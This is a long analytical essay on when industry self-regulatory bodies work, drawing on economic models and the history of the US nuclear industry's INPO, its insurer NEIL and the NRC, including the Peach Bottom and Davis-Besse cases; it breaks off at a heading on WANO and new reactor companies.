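# When industry safety bodies work: regulation, insurance and membership in hazardous industries and frontier AI

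## Why hazardous industries police themselves, and why it often fails

A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry creates or funds to set standards for its members and check whether they meet them. Nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil, finance and shipping all have such bodies, and frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest available level of capability) are now building their own. Some bodies publish a code of good practice and leave each member to report its own progress once a year. Others visit plants, collect accident reports, share the lessons and press the weakest members to improve. Many of these use peer evaluation, in which the inspecting team includes staff on loan from other firms in the industry.

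Industry self-regulation falls between pure voluntarism and state regulation. Under pure voluntarism, each firm makes whatever promises it likes and answers to nobody for them. Under state regulation, a public authority writes the rules and punishes firms that break them. Under self-regulation, firms answer to one another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes it as the voluntary association of firms to control their collective action. Some versions also have legal force. In what *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) calls enforced self-regulation, each firm writes its own rules, and a public authority ratifies them and enforces them when the firm fails to.

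### Shared reputation

Companies that pay to let competitors inspect their plants do so mostly because a competitor's accident hurts them too. Customers, neighbours and legislators usually can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so a disaster at one plant lowers their opinion of every plant that resembles it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can damage for all the others.

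Share prices offer some evidence that one firm's failure can harm others in its industry. Barnett and King cite work by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that a drug recall took 1 percent off a portfolio of 50 rival drug makers' shares, and that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company doing the recalling. Electric utilities as a group lost value after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up in response to the accident, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." These studies show that the harm spreads, but not why. Investors may have expected lost sales or new rules for the whole industry, or they may have learnt something about a technology that all the firms use.

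Governments sometimes lump firms together too. When US officials couldn't work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, Congress charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

Danger alone doesn't seem to make firms organise. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted about seven national trade associations in the United States, out of thousands, that had codes of environmental management, mostly in industries the public distrusted. Drug makers had no such code and no plans for one, even though a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. Patients feel the benefits of drugs directly, and according to Nash, the industry saw no need for a code.

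Firms may also regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this. Citizens who want a stricter law must first pay to organise and lobby. If firms voluntarily clean up just enough, the further improvement from a law is no longer worth that cost, so the citizens don't lobby. Both sides can be better off because neither has to pay for a political fight. The paper also found that firms cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which it used as a measure of the threat of regulation. On this account, firms do only enough to keep the public from lobbying, which could be much less than the hazard warrants, and their effort should fade if the threat of regulation does.

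### Free riding and adverse selection

A shared interest in safety isn't enough to make an individual firm pay for it. The following invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose an industry has twenty firms, and each can spend 10 a year on safety to cut its yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident costs the firm that has it 400 and the other nineteen 50 each, or 950 between them. By spending the 10, a firm saves itself an average of 4 a year (1% of 400) and saves the others 9.5 (1% of 950). The total saving of 13.5 exceeds the 10 spent, but the firm gets back only 4 of it, so it doesn't spend the money. The other nineteen make the same choice, and every firm ends up 3.5 a year worse off than if all had paid.

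This is free riding: enjoying the reputation or protection that a joint effort provides without bearing one's share of its cost. Even if nineteen firms did pay, the twentieth would do better to hold back, since it would collect 9.5 from their care for nothing and would keep only 3.5 after paying its own way. (The sums also leave out everyone outside the industry. If an accident kills neighbours and nobody makes the firms pay for that, then 13.5 understates the value of care, and even a perfectly disciplined industry would spend too little.)

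Classic work by Olson and Hardin led many scholars to expect that voluntary bodies would never form. Barnett and King recount how Ostrom's fieldwork on fisheries, forests and aquifers changed minds. She found that people managed shared resources quite well where they could negotiate common rules, see whether others kept them, and enforce them. Enforcement can be rough, though. In some New England lobster communities, people cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes (Lenox 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). A chemical company can't do anything like that to a rival. Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding against one another, also rules out many milder penalties, and a member that dislikes the remaining ones can leave.

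A body that starts up anyway runs into adverse selection, in which a lax scheme tends to attract the worst performers because they gain most from its good name. Firms with clean records have little need of membership, but it protects firms with bad records from some public suspicion and lets them argue after an accident that they were following accepted practice. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen". Once every member has adopted the same code, outsiders lose the differences in behaviour that might have helped them identify the bad firms, so a lax body could leave the public worse informed than no body at all. Members who joined in good faith may then slacken too, because membership protects them whether or not they do the work, a problem economists call moral hazard.

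Lenox distinguishes between two kinds of firms that contribute nothing: free riders, which stay outside the industry body, and laggards, which join it. The body can remove laggards by expelling them, but it can't use expulsion against firms that never joined.

### Three preconditions

Three conditions might change the arithmetic:

- A regulatory floor, meaning legally binding minimum requirements that a public authority enforces and that apply whether or not a firm joins the industry's body. A statute that nobody enforces doesn't count.
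- Insurer leverage, an insurer's power to change a firm's conduct by refusing cover, attaching conditions to it or pricing it by safety performance. For this to help a self-regulatory body, the insurer has to act on what the body finds.
- Closed membership, which every firm in the industry needs in practice and which the body can refuse or withdraw, so that leaving or expulsion is costly.

In the example of the twenty firms, a firm that skimps might now face an expected fine of 3, an insurer might take 4 off the premium of a firm that spends, or the body might have a 5% chance each year of expelling a firm that skimps. The table adds each of these to the 4 that the firm saves on its own accidents.

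| What the firm faces | Its gain from spending 10 | Does it spend? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own accident losses only | 4 | No |
| Those losses and the fine | 7 | No |
| Those losses and the premium saving | 8 | No |
| Those losses, the fine and the premium saving | 11 | Yes |
| Those losses and a 5% risk of expulsion that costs it 10 | 4.5 | No |
| Those losses and a 5% risk of expulsion that destroys business worth 200 | 14 | Yes |

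The fine and the premium saving are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The example shows only that moderate pressures can add up. Real fines and premiums could be larger, and a large enough fine would suffice without any industry body.

Insurance weakens a firm's reason to be careful unless the insurer charges it for its own carelessness. In some industries, firms share one another's losses through a mutual insurer that they own. Some insured firms also owe retrospective premiums, which are payments due after an accident, even one at another firm. If a mutual insurer paid the culprit's 400 and split the bill equally among the twenty firms, the culprit would bear 20 of it, and its private gain from spending on safety would drop from 4 to 0.2. The other firms would have more reason to watch it, since each would now lose 70 from its accident instead of 50.

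The expulsion rows depend on whether a firm can operate outside the body and whether the body will actually expel it. The expected loss from the threat is the chance of expulsion multiplied by the loss that follows, so it is zero if either is zero. If no firm can operate without membership but the body never expels anybody, laggards can remain members without risk. If the body expels freely but firms do fine outside, the expected loss is 0.5, and a member under pressure may quit first, as Nash warns. If expulsion would mean a loss of 200, any chance of it above 3% is enough to make the firm spend.

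A serious objection to closed membership is that a cartel would want it too. Lenox notes that some antitrust experts see industry self-regulation as a way for leading firms to force out cheaper rivals. A body that can shut a competitor out of the market therefore tends to need the state's consent, and someone outside the industry has to check that it expels firms because they are unsafe rather than because they are cheaper.

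### Candour and performance

The discussion so far concerns performance, meaning measured safety results such as accidents, emergency shutdowns or toxic releases. Self-regulatory bodies usually also want candour, that is, members' willingness to reveal their errors, near misses and weaknesses to the body and to one another. Serious accidents are rare, so an industry that learns only from them learns slowly. A firm that hears about a rival's near miss can immediately check its own plant for the same fault.

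Even within a single company, staff at each level have an incentive to conceal mistakes and near misses that could have led to a correction, as the blog Understanding Society notes in a discussion of technology failures. Candour is also hard to measure, because a rise in near-miss reports to a safety body could mean that its members have become either more dangerous or more honest.

The two aims can conflict, because firms admit failings more readily when they won't be punished for them, and fines, higher premiums and expulsion are all punishments. Suppose the expected fine of 3 is a 10% chance of paying 30. A firm that skimps on safety and keeps quiet expects to lose 3, but one that skimps and admits it loses 30 for certain if the industry body passes its findings to the regulator. If the regulator waived the fine for every firm that confessed, more firms would confess, but a firm could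 also skimp, confess and pay nothing, so the fine would no longer give it a reason to spend on safety. It is probably better to waive the fine only for firms that also repair the fault, or to keep most of the body's findings confidential and report only the worst cases. Both options encourage honesty but somewhat weaken the pressure on firms to spend on safety.

This trade may be less bad than the arithmetic suggests, because people within a firm have different interests. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Braithwaite's years of watching government inspectors in coal mines and nursing homes. Inspectors who acted like tough enforcers learnt little, while friendly ones got tip-offs, sometimes from a safety director whose head office had refused to pay for a repair and who wanted the inspector to insist on it. Yet Ayres and Braithwaite think the friendliness worked partly because the agency could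 punish. Some informants feared punishment and reckoned that helpful people would be the last to suffer it. So a threat against head office may make the people further down more candid. But these are field observations of public inspectors with legal powers, and it's unclear how far they apply to a private body that depends on its members for its budget.

### Punishment in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite made this combination of friendliness and threat into a general theory. A regulator should begin by cooperating, turn tough when a firm cheats, and forgive it when it reforms, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat. This gives firms with different motives a reason to cooperate. Those that care only about money want to avoid penalties, while those that want to do the right thing cooperate because the regulator hasn't insulted them by treating them as crooks. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester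 Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War and estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This is one official's impression of wartime price control, but it illustrates why visibly punishing a few firms might help keep the others compliant.

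The regulator needs a graded set of responses, which Ayres and Braithwaite draw as a pyramid. At the bottom is persuasion, which regulators use most. Above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. A similar pyramid applies to whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to direct rules with automatic punishment. On this view, self-regulation works because everyone can see the stricter stages above it. Trade associations may then help discipline members whose behaviour could lead to stricter laws for the rest.

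A regulator that can only punish firms by closing them down has little power over them, because they know the penalty is too drastic for nearly every offence. The same should hold for an industry body that can only expel members. In the invented example, a 5% chance of losing business worth 200 is a powerful threat, but that threat disappears if the body would never expel anyone. A body with lesser penalties, such as poor grades, follow-up visits or a private conversation with the chief executive, can apply pressure long before expulsion and make expulsion more believable.

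The evidence for the theory in the 1992 book is weaker than its influence would suggest. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies did find a cluster of "benign big guns", agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data couldn't measure whether those agencies achieved more than the others. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators must respond to more than a firm's attitude, including the way the firm operates and thinks. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the big gun as a general theory of social action because nonviolent resistance to regimes has succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. That finding applies only loosely to factory inspection, though it suggests that threats can backfire. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory,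 Braithwaite insists on involving third parties because he expects money to corrupt any arrangement that involves only the state and business. He has many kinds of outsider in mind, and an insurer with its own money at risk could be one, provided the insured firms don't control it.

### Norms without sanctions

Some scholars think this focus on penalties misses how industries work. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue in *Industry self regulation* that self-regulation can be effective in at least some contexts, and that economists have largely ignored it because they study individuals rather than groups. People who run similar plants meet, share information and develop what Gunningham and Rees call an industrial morality, a shared sense of how a decent firm in their business behaves.

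King and Lenox, who tested this view against its rival, describe how self-regulation could work without formal penalties. A chief executive whose company ranks last, even in a closed meeting, is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters to him. Over time, the industry's code may also lead managers to care about the neighbours' safety and see it as part of their job. Some safety measures pay for themselves, so firms only need to hear about them.

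This is all consistent with the arithmetic of the twenty firms. If sharing know-how cut the cost of the safety work from 10 to 3, every firm would do it out of self-interest. If the cost stayed at 10, a chief executive who would give up more than 6 a year to avoid looking bad in front of nineteen peers would pay for the work even without a fine, an insurer or the threat of expulsion. The disagreement is about whether avoiding shame is usually worth that much to executives, and whether it is worth that much at the firms that care least.

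Braithwaite's fieldwork gives some support to the view that norms influence firms. In places where nursing home inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making homes still often agreed to expensive changes, and when he asked why, managers told him that it was the law or that it was best for the residents. Ayres and Braithwaite nevertheless concluded that firms driven by money will exploit a system that relies only on persuasion. Gunningham's earlier report, *Policing Pollution* (1994), identified collective action problems in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry. Andrew King reviewed research on several industries in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, and put a direct way to sanction non-compliant firms first among the things that effective programmes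 need.

Norms and penalties arrived together in American nuclear power, the best-known success story, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees credits the industry's safety improvement to "communitarian regulation" and devotes a chapter to industrial morality. But when James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed the reasons INPO works, he included insurance rates as well as confidentiality and pressure from the industry. A cleaner test would need an industry with the meetings, the code and the shared know-how but no penalties.

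## US nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident asked for strict federal standards, but it also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities that owned the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

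Until then the utilities had mostly kept to themselves. Officials quoted in Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* remembered each company as an island or an independent barony. According to Rees, the accident made them all fear the unsafe utilities in their own ranks. They also had a lot of money at stake. Ellis reports that American utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and that the industry lost billions of dollars when it cancelled 97.

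Ellis also describes the founding as less voluntary than it might look. A strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, drove it, and the utilities faced an ultimatum to join. It helped that they were regional companies that seldom competed, ran nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect. A chemical company would give away much more by letting rivals walk through its plant.

INPO is a non-profit company that gets most of its money from members' dues. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member utilities. It doesn't lobby or campaign for nuclear power, because it thinks this would damage its credibility.

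### How INPO grades a plant

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore oil. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, describes INPO's methods. Its figures date from about 2010, when INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years.

An INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and couldn't come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant sent ahead, two weeks at the plant, a week writing up its findings and perhaps another week reviewing them with INPO's president. At the plant, the team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. It also examined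 matters that no single department was responsible for, such as training and how the plant corrected its own faults. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to merely tick boxes.

The plant then had to write down what it would do about each problem. If the plant was performing poorly, INPO followed its progress more closely and arranged help, sometimes from staff at other plants.

INPO also graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent, or roughly seven to ten sites, had a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant operational problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

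INPO announced the grades at a conference of chief executives, usually in November. Its president told the 26 utility heads the grade of every site in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it immediately, and those with other low grades usually described what they were doing to improve them. At a dinner for the whole conference afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. One former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

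This is very close to the kind of embarrassment that King and Lenox suggested might work without formal penalties. But the people in that room can do more than disapprove, because they fund INPO, some sit on its board, and they can offer to lend staff to a struggling utility.

INPO has changed since then. The table compares the spill commission's figures with more recent ones, mostly from an account of its work that INPO wrote in January 2025 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

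| | About 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member utilities | 26 | 22 |
| Operating reactors | 104 | 94 |
| People at INPO | About 400, including 60 on loan | About 375, including 70 on loan |
| Annual budget | $99 million | About $110 million |
| Full evaluation of a site | Every two years | About every four years, with a smaller visit in between |

The full evaluations now also serve as peer reviews for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart, and still take 18 to 25 people. The smaller visit has a base team of four, which INPO enlarges if the plant is doing badly. Between visits, INPO staff members each follow about six plants, studying their operating data and sending the plants' managers a summary twice a quarter.

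INPO now gives its strongest plants the least attention. In an interview published as *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), the executive in charge of this work said that just under 70 percent of the stations INPO oversees, including some abroad, were in the lightest category of monitoring, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030. Monitoring strong plants less is a sensible use of limited staff, but I would expect it to give faults that don't show up in the data longer to grow. INPO could also meet the 90 percent target by grading plants more gently rather than improving them.

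### The regulator underneath

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the minimum requirements, licenses and inspects reactors, and can fine their owners or order a plant to shut. Its inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's evaluators judge it against standards that often go further. The NRC also relies on operating data that INPO collects, and it accepts the industry's accreditation of training programmes as a way to meet a federal training rule.

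This floor may not have been very firm while INPO was making its name. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, investigated the NRC for two years in the mid-1990s and concluded that it had given in to the industry. The group's report, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The group looked at 62 high-priority safety issues from 1984 onwards and found that the NRC had closed 33 of them without requiring any change. It also counted 76 high-priority improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants.

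The group was campaigning, and closing an issue without a new rule isn't necessarily negligent, because some suspected problems turn out to need no repair. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had similar worries. It found that the plants' owners, not the NRC, were the first to identify all 16 significant events the agency reported for 1993. In 1997 it criticised the NRC for sometimes failing to act aggressively or make owners fix problems on time. Senator Joseph Lieberman described that criticism at a 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999).

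Lieberman had also seen the NRC act forcefully. His state, Connecticut, had four reactors reputed to be among the best run in the country, but all four ended up shut down and on the NRC's list of problem plants. The agency let one of them, Millstone 3, restart in July 1998 only after one of its most extensive safety reviews. The owners of all four had belonged to INPO throughout, so membership hadn't prevented the decline.

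So INPO developed on top of government regulation that set minimum standards but had gaps. The NRC could be slow and lenient about individual repairs, but it could also keep a plant closed, which stopped the plant from earning money.

### What the insurers add

Owners of nuclear plants need two kinds of insurance, and only one of them makes much use of INPO's work.

Liability insurance compensates the public for injury and damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries $500 million of insurance from a private pool. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives these figures and lists a possible 5 percent surcharge, or about $7.9 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe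 about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

As in the invented example of the twenty firms, this gives owners a reason to watch one another. But the maximum charge per reactor is the same for careful and careless owners, so it gives them little extra reason to look after their own plants. The Act also caps the industry's total liability at a little over $16 billion, so owners wouldn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. After Three Mile Island, the private pools paid out about $71 million of the $140 million of cover available, so the other utilities didn't have to contribute.

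Property insurance covers damage to the plant itself. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might not be able to pay to stabilise and decontaminate a wrecked reactor, so it began to require this insurance as well. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer. AM Best (2025), a credit rating agency, reports that NEIL aims to be able to pay for two total losses and can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it needs more money, though it has never done so. NEIL also has its own loss-prevention department, backed by nuclear engineers, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on INPO's judgment.

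NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades. Around 2010, NEIL's staff could look at the grades at INPO's office but couldn't take copies. By 2025, the members had told INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports, which NEIL now reads for problems that might affect whether a plant is insurable.

The spill commission thought this gave utilities a "tremendous financial incentive" to do what INPO recommends. But it did not say how large the discount was, and the saving could be small compared with the cost of running a reactor. The threat of losing insurance is probably a stronger incentive than the discount.

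### Why nobody leaves

NEIL requires the companies it insures to be active members of INPO. A company that leaves INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will get equivalent oversight elsewhere. As of about 2010, no company had tried this, and the spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss withdrawing coverage from any that did.

The insurance requirement makes INPO membership close to a legal requirement. NRC rules require reactor owners to have property insurance, only NEIL sells it, and NEIL wants its customers to belong to INPO. The NRC does let an owner show equivalent financial protection instead of buying a policy, and NEIL can accept another form of oversight. But a utility would have to build its own substitutes for both INPO and NEIL, and it's hard to see what it would gain.

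INPO can also suspend a member. Its policy for utilities that don't respond starts with talks between chief executives, moves on to the member's board of directors, and ends with suspension. This resembles the pyramid of penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. INPO's account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report states that every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor has kept up continuous membership, so it has evidently never reached the top of the pyramid. (Some of the start-ups now designing small reactors have had little contact with INPO at all.)

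INPO's reputation for toughness rests on a case in which it got its way without suspending anyone.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO wasn't satisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters that explained how worried it was.

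On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a recovery plan, and INPO convened an industry panel that condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the rest of the industry concluded that INPO had a great deal of clout.

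I think the dates support a more modest conclusion. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric with inspections, meetings and letters for 27 months before the shutdown and didn't get what it wanted. After the shutdown, the plant couldn't restart until the NRC agreed. A hostile verdict from INPO's panel could then cost the company money, because the NRC was deciding whether to accept the plan that the panel had condemned.

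The spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order. If that's right, INPO's most effective act in those 27 months was to alarm the regulator. INPO deserves even less credit for the shutdown if the NRC acted mainly on what it had learnt itself about the sleeping operators.

My guess is that without the NRC, INPO would have lost its dispute with Philadelphia Electric or taken years longer to win it. INPO might have suspended the company, and NEIL might have responded by withdrawing the plant's insurance. But INPO had no record of suspending anyone, and losing the insurance would have been far less serious if the NRC hadn't required it, so the insurer's leverage came partly from the regulator. Rees emphasizes shared norms, but he also treats the NRC as an essential background threat.

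Even so, the NRC might not have been able to do the job alone. It could keep the reactors shut, but it didn't usually judge the people who ran the company. Ten years later, the GAO was still criticising it for leaving the competence of plant managers out of its inspections, as Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. INPO does evaluate corporate management, and its executive told Gallier that the NRC typically doesn't. A panel of fellow utility executives could also tell Philadelphia Electric that its management had failed without being dismissed as bureaucrats who had never run a plant.

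### Staying candid when grades cost money

A plant manager who speaks frankly to an INPO evaluator may help lower the plant's grade, raise its insurance premium and humiliate its chief executive in front of his peers. INPO has several ways to encourage frankness despite these risks.

INPO handles lessons from accidents separately from grades. Members must report events and equipment failures to INPO, the most urgent within six working days. INPO looks for patterns and sends out reports. Every plant must evaluate and act on the recommendations in the most serious reports, and evaluators later check whether the plant's response worked. Around 2010, when INPO posted a lesson from an inspection on its private website, it removed the plant's name so that other plants could learn from the mistake without knowing who had made it.

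INPO also limits who can see its evaluations. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. The NRC can observe some evaluations if the utility agrees, and receives some of INPO's operating data.

The NRC does hear about the worst problems. Around 2010, INPO met the agency four times a year to discuss trends and notified it of serious problems at specific plants. Under INPO's current policy, if it finds something a utility should report to the NRC, it tells the utility first so that the utility can report it. If the utility has broken federal rules and doesn't report it, INPO is responsible for making sure the NRC finds out. This policy is one of the compromises between candour and punishment described earlier.

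Plants also have reasons not to hide faults. The evaluators spend two weeks in the plant, and some of them do the same jobs elsewhere, so they know where faults are likely to be. INPO also assesses how well a plant notices and corrects its own mistakes and how well it uses the system for sharing experience. A plant that reports a fault and repairs it may therefore get a better grade than one whose fault the evaluators discover.

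The law has helped INPO keep its information private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events at plants. INPO had given the NRC the reports on condition that the agency wouldn't release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under an exemption for confidential commercial information, and the two sides spent eight years in court.

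In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. Under the court's older test, commercial information counted as confidential if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The judges kept that test for information that the government compels people to provide, but held that an agency may withhold information a company supplies voluntarily if the company wouldn't customarily release that kind of information to the public.

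The group objected that the NRC had the power to demand these reports, and that agencies and companies could now keep things secret by agreeing to treat them as voluntary. The majority answered that the Act doesn't oblige an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. The objection still seems good to me as a matter of policy, because the ruling makes it easy for a regulator and an industry that get on well to avoid scrutiny. But without the ruling, INPO might have stopped giving the NRC these reports, and then the public wouldn't have seen them either.

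It is hard to establish whether all this keeps people candid. INPO says that frank conversations with plant staff depend on confidentiality, which is plausible but also suits INPO. Candour has failed in some cases. In 1988 an employee of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an INPO member, made 24 allegations to the NRC about the utility's Watts Bar plant, including that people had falsified documents and covered up improprieties. The NRC confirmed 23 of them, according to the Project on Government Oversight.

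### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors run much better than they did when INPO began. The spill commission reported that the industry had greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) and had cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. The median capability factor, roughly the share of maximum output that a plant can produce, was about 91 percent from 2007 to 2014 in Ellis's figures and above 93 percent at the end of 2024.

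Capability mainly measures reliability. A well-maintained plant is usually both safer and more reliable, but an owner can raise a plant's output for a while by putting off a shutdown needed for inspection or repair.

Recent results are more mixed. Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO also wants to halve the number of what it calls consequential events from the 2021 level. These events could be precursors to something worse. In January 2025 it wrote that this goal was "proving to be challenging", but a year later its executive told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both could be true if the early targets were easy. Outsiders can't easily check, because INPO keeps its plant-by-plant evaluation results private.

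It's also hard to say how much of the long-run improvement is due to INPO. Every American utility with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and a lot else changed over the same period.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC wrote new rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and it would have enforced them with or without INPO. The utilities also gained decades of experience with the same machines and could fix early faults in design and maintenance. Some plants also closed, and the country now has 94 operating reactors, down from 110 in the mid-1990s. If owners tended to close their worst plants, the median would have risen even if none of the others had improved.

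From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, whose income depended on market prices. The head of the NRC had warned in 1996 that competition might push owners to cut spending enough to compromise safety. The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, on measures such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. She found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors were producing more electricity.

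This is better evidence than a simple comparison of the 1980s with today, because the reactors that weren't sold show roughly what would have happened without the sales. It suggests that an owner's incentives affect safety even when the oversight stays the same. An owner who sells power at market prices loses revenue whenever a reactor trips, and may take more care for that reason alone. But INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors, so Hausman's comparison doesn't measure the effect of either body. It also can't rule out that the same owners would have taken more risks without that oversight.

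The best evidence for INPO's own contribution is probably its work on particular faults. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of main generator failures that hindered production or prolonged an outage doubled, and scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) from generator problems rose from about two a year to five. INPO began sending specialist teams to review generators in 2004 and stopped once performance had improved. After basic mistakes by reactor operators increased in 2016, INPO visited more than 20 sites, and it reports that operators' performance then improved and stayed better.

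In these cases the improvement came soon after a specific action by INPO, and general learning or new owners would be less likely to explain that timing. But INPO chose the examples, and it steps in when a trend looks unusually bad, so some of those trends would have improved anyway. I'd guess INPO made a real difference, especially to the weakest plants in its first decade or so, but I don't know of any study that isolates its effect.

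### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial about the industry that funds it. The funding alone doesn't seem decisive, since industry fees also covered nearly all of the NRC's budget in the 1990s. The utilities' control over INPO is more troubling, because their chief executives sit on its board, approve its budget and choose its president.

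INPO's defenders can reply that those executives want tough inspections of one another's plants, because an accident at any plant would hurt them all. This is a good answer when one bad plant endangers many good ones, but it is less convincing when every utility overlooks the same problem or wants to avoid paying for the same repair.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell which situation the industry is in. People who live near a plant can read the NRC's inspection findings, but they can't find out its INPO grade. Publishing the grades would add pressure from neighbours, investors and politicians, but it might also make evaluators reluctant to give a 4 and plant staff more guarded. I don't think there is enough evidence to know which effect would be larger.

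The most damaging case for INPO and the NRC is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor found a roughly football-sized hole in the steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and over several years the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

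All three preconditions were in place. FirstEnergy, which owned the plant, had a licence from the NRC, had to carry property insurance and belonged to INPO. Since INPO visited each plant about every two years, its evaluators must have been there at least once while the acid was causing corrosion.

The NRC nearly caught the problem in the autumn of 2001. After other plants of the same general type found cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until the middle of February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

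One reply is that the industry learnt from the failure. In 2003 INPO started special visits to check this type of reactor for leaks and corrosion, and in 2004 it published principles for safety culture, which it now examines in every evaluation. The hole also didn't lead to an accident, and INPO exists to help the industry change its practices after near misses like this one.

But the repair crew found the hole while working on something else, after everyone's oversight had missed it. INPO and the NRC both relied heavily on what the plant's staff recorded and told them about the lid, so when the staff overlooked or misdescribed the corrosion, a second set of inspectors added much less protection than it seemed to.

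## Nuclear power with fewer conditions: WANO and the new reactor companies

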